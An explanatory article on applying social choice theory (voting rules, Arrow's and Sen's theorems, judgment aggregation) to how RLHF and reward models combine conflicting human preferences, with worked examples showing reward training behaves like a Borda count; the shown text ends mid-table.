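# Voting, deliberation, debate and checks and balances as ways for AI systems to resolve disagreement

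## What it means to settle disagreement by a procedure

People disagree about how AI systems should behave, and AI systems disagree with one another about what is true, but whoever builds or uses such a system still needs one answer. Methods for turning many views into one decision are much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the formal study of them to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda. Researchers now apply these methods, along with ideas from public deliberation, courtroom argument and the separation of powers, to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

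OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers to contested questions. In one case, a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. One answer lists environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and leaves the choice to the user. Another calls eating beef a personal right and warns against restricting diets. A third defends beef as cultural heritage, and a fourth tells people to stop because cows are sentient.

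In the data OpenAI released, fourteen people ranked these answers. Seven ranked the balanced answer above the personal-rights answer, six ranked it below, and one ranked them equal. Nine called the answer against beef unacceptable, including one who rejected all four answers. Ten said that the correct answer depends on a person's values or culture.

To decide what the chatbot should say, a developer could treat the rankings as rough measurements of quality, average out the errors and compute the one best answer. This approach treats the six people who preferred the personal-rights answer as mistaken. Or the developer could treat the fourteen participants as parties to a decision and adopt a rule for deciding. The result then depends on the rule. A simple majority picks the balanced answer by one vote. A two-thirds requirement picks neither of the leading answers. If each participant can block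 an answer, none passes. A lottery in proportion to support would pick the personal-rights answer nearly half the time.

A procedure for settling disagreement can combine participants' views as they stand, try to change those views, or divide the power to act on them. *Voting* applies an aggregation rule, a fixed method that turns many inputs into one collective result. In *deliberation*, participants exchange reasons and may revise their views before anyone decides. In *debate*, two sides argue against each other and a judge, who may know less than either, picks a winner. A *veto* lets one person or agent stop a decision but not replace it.

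OpenAI used a mixture, taking advice from the public but making the decisions itself. Its researchers compared the participants' rankings with the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and found agreement about 80% of the time. They turned some of the disagreements into proposals, and after internal review the company adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, reduced the same participants' stated criteria for a good answer to about four compatible ones per question. They acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant perspectives in the pool, and that there is no single correct way to aggregate preferences.

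### Three kinds of disagreement

The beef case is a disagreement among people over values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how often similar disagreements occur in ordinary training data. It used two datasets in which several annotators, people recruited to judge model outputs, had compared the same pairs of responses. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. One prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea and the other listed methods, so an annotator's choice depended partly on what they thought a chatbot should refuse to do.

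"Values" is too grand a word for many of these disagreements. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues classified by hand, the most common cause was verbosity, which played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other. Still, the annotators usually disagreed because they wanted different things, not because anyone had misread something. Factual errors and garbled text in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements.

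Models can also disagree over facts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test in which nine language models judged about 1,000 items with known correct labels. All nine were right on 29% of the items, all nine were wrong on 5.1%, and they split on the remaining two thirds. In each split at least one model was wrong, and the researchers could check the labels to see which, but there are no correct labels for the disagreement about beef.

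Disagreement can also arise inside a single system if its designers want it to take several moral theories seriously. A theory that counts only consequences may favor a lie that a theory of duties forbids. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that ethical principles could act as the "voters", each ranking the system's possible outputs. This case is awkward because there is no agreed correct answer to check the result against, and losing a vote doesn't wrong a theory, though people who hold the theory might have a complaint.

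### Accuracy and fairness

Political philosophers have long argued about whether collective decisions should be right or fair. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) describes the two positions in their pure forms. On the epistemic view, there is a fact about which outcome is best, independent of the procedure, and better procedures find that outcome more often. On the procedural view, there is no such fact, and an outcome is right because the right procedure produced it.

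When a question has a factual answer, we can judge a procedure by its accuracy. Suppose voters choose between two options, each voter has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. List and Goodin calculate that the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 93% with 51. We cannot do this calculation for the beef question, because nobody can assign a probability that a participant is "right". We therefore cannot show that a larger panel would get closer to the truth.

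Procedures also differ in how they treat the people involved, including whether they count each person's vote equally and whether they favor one option from the outset. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1952 theorem by Kenneth May that states such properties as exact conditions. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats voters equally, treats options equally and responds positively to changes in the vote, so an option never loses because someone switched to supporting it.

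With two options, majority rule can be defended on grounds of both accuracy and fairness. With three or more, accuracy and fairness can favor different rules. List and Goodin think this matters little because, with more than about fifty voters, the common rules find the correct option almost equally often, so people could choose among them on grounds of fairness. But their calculations assume that voters' errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found 51 items on which all nine models were wrong, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Panels of models and annotators are also usually much smaller than fifty.

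The two tests are not entirely separate either. The philosopher David Estlund argues that the contrast between procedural and epistemic virtues needs questioning, and the beef case gives some reason to agree. How much beef production adds to greenhouse gas emissions is a factual matter, even if what to do about it is not. What a given population thinks is also a factual matter, and a survey can get it wrong.

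Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a more practical way to sort the cases, by the role annotators are supposed to play. They may *extend* the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about the world or about what a community believes. Or they may have *authority*, so that their choice gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees with it.

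The role annotators play affects almost every design decision. A developer who wants them to extend company policy should choose people who will reproduce it, and can overrule them freely. A developer who wants evidence should choose experts if the question is a technical fact, and a representative sample if it is public opinion. A developer who gives annotators authority should also use a random or representative sample and, on Coyne's account, agree to be bound by their decisions. The role also affects how to interpret agreement among annotators, a common quality check. High agreement is a good sign if they are all judging by the same standard, but there is no reason to expect it from people who represent a divided public.

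By these criteria, the participants in OpenAI's survey were closer to witnesses than to legislators, because they had to read English and the company kept the final say. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the role for each. For beef, that might mean asking experts about emissions and a representative group about how far a chatbot should push its users. Whether the losing side has reason to accept a result is a further question, about legitimacy.

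### How judgments become training

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue text plausibly but not to behave well. The main method for the next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, and then use the scores to train the language model.

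The *Bradley–Terry model* connects scores to comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Seven of the thirteen people (54%) who took a side between the two leading beef answers chose the balanced one. That comparison alone gives a score gap of about 0.15.

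In the last step developers train the *policy*, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training pushes the policy toward high scores but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The policy maximizes

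average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. In the ideal case, the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(β × score).

Policy training can turn a narrow split into a near certainty. Considering only the two beef answers, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either. With β at 10, a score gap of 0.15 gives the balanced answer about 82% of the probability. With β at 30, it gets about 99%. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor when the reward model learns its scores can grow during policy training.

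Many developers discard information even earlier, by keeping only the majority's choice on each pair. A 7–6 split then looks the same as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both on majority labels and on every individual label. With either kind of label, the models produced similar score gaps on pairs that divided annotators and pairs on which they agreed. The voting rule this training amounts to can be identified fairly exactly, and it depends on the details of the pipeline.

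*Constitutional AI* replaces much of the human comparison work with a written list of principles, the constitution. A language model drafts a response and revises it several times, each time using a principle from the list, and developers train on the final draft. Another model then uses some of the principles to pick the better response in each pair, and developers train the reward model on these choices. People can still disagree about which principles belong on the list and what to do when two of them conflict. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers gathered input from a representative sample of US adults, used it to write a "Public" constitution, and trained a model on that constitution.

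The model that compares responses in this method is a *language model as judge*. Developers also use these judges to evaluate finished systems, because they are cheaper and faster than people. Zhang and colleagues found that they consistently pick a winner even where human annotators disagree. Their verdicts can therefore penalize a system for responding with a clarifying question, or for refusing a request that some annotators thought it should refuse.

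### The case for using social choice theory

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who face conflicting feedback should use social choice theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the replies. They expect the resulting system to be fairer because it takes account of a broader group, and feedback on factual questions to be more accurate because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. They also expect the result to be more widely accepted. They support the claim about accuracy with research on voting over facts. The other two benefits are plausible expectations, and only a study of actual users could confirm wider acceptance.

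In a basic version of RLHF, one person ranks the candidate responses to a prompt, and the training formula later blends the rankings from different prompts and people. In one proposal, Conitzer and colleagues would instead have a jury rank the same responses, combine the jurors' rankings with an explicit voting rule, and train the reward model on the combined ranking. The developer would then have to choose a rule openly, and outsiders could criticize the choice.

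An obvious worry is that combined input may be inconsistent even if every individual is consistent. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle, and it means that no option beats both of the others. Three well-known voting methods each rank a different option first on these ballots.

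Majority votes on yes-or-no questions can also contradict each other. Suppose a chatbot may give an answer only if the answer is both accurate and harmless. One annotator thinks it is both, a second thinks it is accurate but harmful, and a third thinks it is harmless but inaccurate. Two of the three find the answer accurate and two find it harmless, but two also want to block it. A system trained on all three majority verdicts would have inconsistent training data.

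Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theory, which discovered these problems, also provides tools for preventing them. The reply is fair but limited, because impossibility theorems show that no voting rule has every property one might want. A stronger argument for their position is that developers aggregate preferences even when they don't think about it. Training one reward model on many people's comparisons combines those people's preferences, in a way that Conitzer and colleagues call intransparent or flawed.

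Sometimes a developer could avoid making a single decision for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a group that cannot agree on a restaurant can split up, and that different communities could likewise have different AI systems. They also warn that separate systems may divide people needlessly, and that systems with competing goals may come into conflict. OpenAI invests in personalization but says that defaults remain powerful, so somebody still has to choose them.

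Elections are also an imperfect guide to training. Voters usually choose from a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce practically unlimited responses. Halpern and colleagues stress that the reward model has to generalize from a few comparisons to new responses, new prompts and people whose preferences were never collected. Users interact with the trained policy, and training on a reward model that combines preferences well may still produce a policy that does not combine them well.

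## Voting rules and the theorems that limit them

Suppose 100 annotators rank three possible chatbot answers, A, B and C. Of the 100, 55 rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. Standard voting rules produce different winners from these rankings.

*Plurality* counts only first places, so A wins by 55 to 45. A is also the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, because the same 55 annotators prefer it to both B and C. The *Copeland rule* ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win, so it also picks A. The *Borda count* picks B. It gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place.

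| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first places) | 55 | 45 | 0 | A |
| Copeland (head-to-head wins) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda (points) | 110 | 145 | 45 | B |

Dividing each option's points by 200, the maximum, gives its Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers that option to another drawn at random. B scores 72.5% and A scores 55%.

Either winner is defensible. A majority prefers A to every other option. But 45 annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so a developer who wants an answer that few people strongly object to has a reason to choose B.

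The Borda result is harder to defend given that it depends on C, which all 100 annotators rank below B. Without C, each annotator gives one point to the answer they prefer, and A wins by 55 to 45. Adding C makes B win because the 45 annotators who prefer B place C between B and A, which doubles the lead they give B. The 55 who prefer A rank B directly below A, so the lead they give A doesn't change. Halpern and colleagues show that standard reward-model training behaves much like the Borda count, so the choice of which answers to compare can affect the outcome there too.

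### Majorities that go in circles

Head-to-head voting ignores C when it compares A with B, but it can fail to produce a winner. Suppose 25 of the 55 annotators who ranked A first then move C to the top of their rankings and change nothing else.

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 45 | B, C, A |
| 25 | C, A, B |

A still beats B by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 75 to 25, but C now beats A by 70 to 30. This is a Condorcet cycle. Under the Copeland rule, all three options tie with one win each. If the annotators vote on two options at a time and drop the loser, whoever sets the order picks the winner. C wins if A and B are compared first, A wins if B and C are compared first, and B wins if A and C are compared first.

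Other rules break cycles in different ways. In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, *instant runoff*, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes, picks A. *Ranked pairs*, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, picks B, and the Borda count picks C.

Researchers disagree about how often cycles occur. They seem to be rare in political elections. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle somewhere in the rankings becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. The size of the pool can't be the whole explanation, because if voters rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% however many people vote. But the chance rises with the number of options, and a language model can generate as many as anyone wants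 to compare.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda studied particular rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule might have to meet, and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
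- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the result ranks A above B.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.

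Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Head-to-head majority voting fails only social ordering, and the Borda count fails only independence. For example, if the 55 annotators in the earlier 55/45 profile move C from last place to second, A gets 110 points, C gets 100 and B gets 90. A overtakes B even though no annotator has changed how they rank A against B.

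Strictly, independence concerns a change in the rankings like this one, not the removal of an option. Arrow blurred this distinction by illustrating the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote.

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives a short argument that any rule meeting the other four conditions must have a dictator. The argument is as follows.

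1. Suppose every voter puts B at either the very top or the very bottom. Then the collective ranking must do so too. If it instead had A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, every voter could move C above A without altering any comparison that involves B. By independence and transitivity, A would still be at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so weak Pareto puts C above A, which is a contradiction.
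2. Now put B at the bottom of every ballot, and so at the bottom of the collective ranking. Let the voters move B to the top of their ballots one at a time. By step 1, B cannot rise gradually. It jumps from bottom to top when one particular voter, the pivot, moves it.
3. Let the pivot rank A over B over C. The other voters keep B where they had it at the jump and order A and C however they like. Every voter now compares A with B as they did just before the jump, so A ranks above B. Every voter compares B with C as they did just after it, so B ranks above C. A therefore ranks above C, whatever the other voters think. The pivot dictates over every pair that leaves out B.
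4. Repeating the argument with C in place of B yields a voter who dictates between A and B. The pivot's move in step 2 changed the collective ranking of A and B, so this voter must be the pivot.

The proof requires a third option to place between the other two and a finite number of voters. Bonifacio (2026), in *Dictatorial profiles*, gives a different proof and points out that with infinitely many voters there need not be an individual dictator. Surveys have finitely many respondents, so this exception does not apply to them.

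Livson and Prokopenko (2025) proved in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that any rule that meets the other four conditions will, for some set of ballots, produce a cycle that runs through every option. A cycle among three options does no harm if a fourth beats them all, but a developer cannot rely on this, because in the worst case every option is part of the cycle.

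### Strategic votes and private choices

The example in which C moves up to second place also shows how voters can cheat. The 55 annotators who want A lose under the Borda count if they report their true rankings. If 36 of them falsely rank C above B, B drops to 109 points and A wins with 110. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that he intended his scheme for honest people.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently in the 1970s that the problem is general. If a rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one voter always gets their way or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever gain this way, so the theorem implies that the only strategy-proof rules of this kind are dictatorships. With only two options, majority rule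 is strategy-proof because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less.

Amartya Sen's *liberal paradox* (1970) shows that no rule can accept all possible rankings, respect unanimous preferences and satisfy *minimal liberalism*. Minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each get the final say over at least one pair of options that is their own business.

Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, explains the conflict with a version of Sen's original example. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have access to a scandalous book. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it than leave it unread. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so "nobody" beats "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both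 prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", which completes a cycle.

This result requires neither Arrow's independence condition nor a full collective ranking. It arises from what the textbook calls *nosy preferences*, meaning preferences about what other people do or receive. These are common in disputes over AI, where many people object to what a chatbot tells somebody else.

### What each way out gives up

Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from Arrow's theorem, that independence should be weakened. The Borda count meets a weaker version, under which the comparison of A and B may also depend on how many options each voter places between them. The drawback, as shown above, is that the presence of an option nobody wants can change the winner.

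Weakening social ordering helps less. One way is to let collective ties be intransitive, so that A can tie with B and B with C even though A beats C. Gibbard showed that the rules this allows let a fixed group rank one option above another whenever all its members agree, and let each member block any strict ranking they oppose. If all 100 annotators belong to the group, the only strict ranking from the 55/45 profile is B above C.

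Another way around the impossibility is to give up unrestricted domain. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line, such as from permissive to strict, and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favorite in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, head-to-head majorities never cycle and the median voter's favorite wins. With three options, the middle one is never anybody's last choice. The 55/45 profile meets this condition because nobody ranks B last, but the 30/45/25 profile doesn't, since each answer is somebody's last choice. When options differ in more than one respect, as most chatbot answers do, they often can't be placed on a single line.

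Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose the annotators score answers from 0 to 10. If the 55 give A a 7 and B a 6, while the 45 give A a 1 and B a 9, then A averages 4.3 and B averages 7.35. If the 55 instead give A a 9 and B a 1, while the 45 give A a 6 and B a 7, then A averages 7.65 and B averages 3.7. Every annotator ranks A and B the same way in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must treat the two cases the same.

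Averaging scores meets all five of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for scores, but it abandons his assumption that strengths of preference cannot be compared between people. Sen proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not escape Arrow's result unless such comparisons are possible. Grades such as "good" or "poor" require less precision, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a result much like Arrow's applies if people set very different thresholds for each grade. Voters can also exaggerate their scores.

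Finally, a rule can use chance. If a developer draws one annotator at random and adopts their favorite, A wins with 55% probability and B with 45%, and no annotator gains by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to this rule because the votes alone do not determine the winner.

### Majorities that contradict their own reasons

Groups also vote on whether a policy applies to a case. *Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2014) describes the theory of such decisions, which combine opinions on logically connected issues. Suppose a chatbot should refuse a request if the information is both harmful and hard to find elsewhere, and three reviewers apply this policy to one request.

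| Reviewer | Harmful? | Hard to find elsewhere? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities can accept both premises and reject the conclusion, as in the earlier example of an answer that had to be both accurate and harmless. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for questions connected in this way, no method can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of individual judgments, always return a complete and consistent set of verdicts, treat the reviewers equally, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

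In *premise-based* voting, the reviewers vote only on harm and availability, and the policy then determines the decision, so the chatbot refuses. This violates the last of List and Pettit's requirements, because votes on refusal don't count. In *conclusion-based* voting, the reviewers vote only on whether to refuse, so the chatbot answers. This violates completeness, because the group reaches no verdict on the premises and cannot explain its decision.

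If the premises are matters of fact, we can compare the accuracy of the two methods. Suppose each reviewer is right about each premise 60% of the time and all errors are independent. When both premises are true, so that the chatbot should refuse, a three-person panel gets the right result 42% of the time with premise-based voting and 30% with conclusion-based voting. With 51 reviewers, the figures are about 86% and 2%. Conclusion-based voting gets worse with more reviewers because each reviewer has only a 36% chance of being right about both premises.

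The comparison reverses when the chatbot should answer. If both premises are false, the three-person panel is right 88% of the time with premise-based voting and 93% with conclusion-based voting. A developer who worries more about harmful answers than needless refusals therefore has a reason to have the panel vote on the premises, especially if the panel is large.

But premise-based voting is easier to manipulate. Reviewer 2, who thinks the chatbot should answer, can get that result by falsely voting that the information is harmless. And if "harmful" is a value judgment with no correct answer, premise-based voting is no longer more accurate, yet it still overrides two of the three reviewers on what the chatbot should do.

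### Mishra's case against universal alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses Arrow's and Sen's theorems to argue that RLHF cannot democratically align an AI system with everyone. Arrow's theorem implies that any voting rule that respects unanimity, avoids cycles and satisfies independence gives all the power to one annotator. Mishra infers that there is no unique voting rule for training a model that treats annotators equally. Sen's theorem implies that no democratic method can protect the private ethical preferences of more than one person. Mishra recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups instead of a single system for everybody.

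The inference about equal treatment is too strong. The Borda count and many other rules that violate independence treat all annotators alike and have no dictator. Under Arrow's theorem, a developer must choose which condition to give up, but doesn't have to give up democracy.

Mishra's argument therefore depends on how much independence matters. The condition can seem too strict for elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election, where independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot. Independence is more attractive for chatbots, because the options are often just the answers a model happened to generate. It is hard to see why sampling answer C should affect whether users get A or B. This makes Mishra's case stronger than the usual reply to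 Arrow suggests.

Another premise is that annotators might rank the answers in any order. Researchers often assume instead that each person judges answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, such as detail or caution. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) compares this assumption to the restricted domains of social choice theory. But the restriction is too weak to rule out cycles. With two features, three answers that do not lie on a straight line can be ranked in any of the six possible orders, depending on the weights a person gives the features.

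The premise that developers have only rankings is easier to reject. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of additive model to represent how much each person gains or loses. Its methods maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group. The researchers illustrated them with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. This approach avoids Arrow's theorem only if one person's gains can be compared with another's losses, and pairwise choices alone do not establish that they can.

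Mishra also treats a possible failure as certain, concluding that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Arrow and Sen proved that each rule fails for some possible set of preferences. Whether a given population has such preferences is an empirical question. Mishra illustrates the choice between rules with the 30/45/25 profile, where a failure does occur, but misreports the results. Plurality picks B, not A, and majority voting picks no winner because of the cycle.

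Mishra's example for Sen's theorem has a similar problem. Two annotators judge three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). The first ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences means ranking 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. But the resulting ranking, 2, 3, 1, is consistent and violates no unanimous preference. The conflict would appear if the second annotator's ranking were 1, 2, 3 and each annotator had the final say over one pair. Sen's theorem is sound, but it applies to fewer disputes than Mishra suggests.

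Giving separate groups their own AI systems does not avoid Sen's conflict. If Prude and Lewd each have an assistant that follows its owner's wishes, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd. Narrow alignment protects private choices but gives up a preference that both people share. That may well be the right tradeoff, since the shared preference rests on each person's wish to control what the other reads.

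A more modest aim is to act on whatever people agree about. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, a student essay by Reddy, describes such a proposal by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit, who would fall back on basic rights where society is truly divided. In the 55/45 profile, agreement rules out C but leaves the choice between A and B open.

Mishra's recommendation that developers disclose their voting rules doesn't depend on any impossibility theorem. The 55/45 profile contains no cycle and no dishonest votes, but someone who knew all 100 rankings would still need to know the rule to predict whether the chatbot would give answer A or answer B.

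## The voting rule implied by training on human preferences

The standard formula for training a reward model on human comparisons implies a voting rule, though developers rarely think of themselves as choosing one. If a Bradley–Terry reward model has unlimited comparisons and can assign any score to any answer, it ranks answers by their Borda scores. In the 55/45 profile, it therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A.

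### Why reward models rank by Borda score

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the key equation in 1929 while studying tournament results, and others later rediscovered it. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for reward models. Suppose a developer repeatedly draws two answers at random from the same pool and asks a random annotator which is better. σ(t) denotes the Bradley–Terry formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

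1. Take one pair of answers, y and z. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer y, and let q = σ(r(y) − r(z)) be the share that the reward model predicts. Training minimizes the loss −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals p.
2. If the score gap between y and z widens slightly, this loss changes at the rate q − p. When the model underestimates support for y, raising y's score therefore reduces the loss.
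3. Raising r(y) widens the gap between y and every opponent by the same amount. At the minimum, no small change in r(y) can reduce the total loss, so q − p must average zero over y's opponents. This is the first-order condition:

   Borda score of y = average over opponents z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

4. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as a tie, all answers face the same opponents. The right-hand side is then the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

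The first-order condition requires the model to match each answer's average win rate, but not the result of each contest. Fitting the model to the 55/45 profile gives B a score of 0.53, A a score of 0 and C a score of −0.99.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The averages match the Borda scores of 0.725 for B, 0.55 for A and 0.225 for C. But the model predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Policy training then magnifies the error. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and β is 10, the trained policy gives B more than 99% of the time.

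The result also applies to *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that DPO and RLHF are equivalent in this idealized setting.

Borda scores favor broadly acceptable answers such as B over answers such as A, which a narrow majority prefers but many people dislike. Critics usually object that the Borda count rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. This problem would matter more for a chatbot that writes poetry.

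### What majority labels change

If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, training implies the Copeland rule instead, as Halpern and colleagues note. In the 55/45 profile, the data would then show A beating B and C every time, and B beating C every time. The average win rates become 100% for A, 50% for B and 0% for C, so A comes first.

Because A never loses in these labels, training would raise its score without limit. Developers can prevent this by penalizing large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that a reward model trained with the usual penalty still ranks answers by average win rate.

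The switch to the Copeland rule also depends on how many people judge each pair. With three random annotators per pair, the majority prefers A to B only 57% of the time, and B still wins with an average of 0.71 to A's 0.57. A overtakes B only with at least 19 annotators per pair. With the small panels common in practice, majority labels produce something between the two rules.

### Near-duplicate answers

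Because reward models rank by Borda score, extra copies of an answer can change the result. Suppose the pool contains nine copies of A, along with B and C. Annotators split evenly between copies, so each copy of A wins half of its eight contests with other copies and 55% of its contests with B and C, for an average of 0.51. B now faces A in nine of its ten contests and averages 0.505. A overtakes B even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

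Language models make this problem likely because they often produce the same answer in slightly different words. The number of paraphrases in the pool depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the answers, so it is weak evidence of what people want. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies are harder to define. Someone who can add answers to the pool could also exploit this weakness.

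Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. The weight w(y) is the share of the space that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the pool. Training then minimizes

−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y preferred to z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²

where the sums run over pairs and over answers, and λ sets the penalty for large scores.

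In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the answers lie at three of its corners. The answer at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) reduces that weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The weights of the other two answers fall only slightly, from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24, so the pair together counts for about as much as the original did alone. Similarly, if the nine copies of A share a weight of one third, B wins again, with a weighted average of 0.65 to A's 0.53.

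Procaccia and colleagues prove that near-copies barely affect the rewards under this method if people value similar answers similarly, but someone has to choose how to measure similarity. Adding the word "not" to an answer can reverse its meaning, while two answers with no words in common can give the same advice. A measure that rates the first pair as similar and the second as different would merge answers that people judge differently and count the same advice twice. The weights also don't fix the original problem with C, which is not a copy of anything and still decides whether A or B wins.

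To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They trained neural networks on two sets of comparisons, one of which included extra near-copies. With standard training, adding the copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With weighted training, the average rewards hardly changed. The result is useful evidence because each answer appeared in only one comparison, as is common in real training, whereas the proofs assume many comparisons of every pair. But the researchers added the duplicates deliberately, and they point out that the test doesn't show how common such duplicates are in practice.

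### Ranking against a unanimous preference

A reward model that can give any answer any score never contradicts a unanimous preference. If everyone ranks B above C, then B does at least as well as C against every other answer and beats C directly, so B has the higher Borda score.

Real reward models have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features of the text. This means they can't change one answer's score without changing the scores of others. Ge and colleagues studied reward models that add up fixed features with adjustable weights, and proved in 2024 that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The proof covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of alternatives.

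In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with an example that needs only one annotator. In a version with numbers, the annotator values an answer at half its level of detail plus its level of caution.

| Answer | Detail | Caution | Value to the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Z | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.55 |

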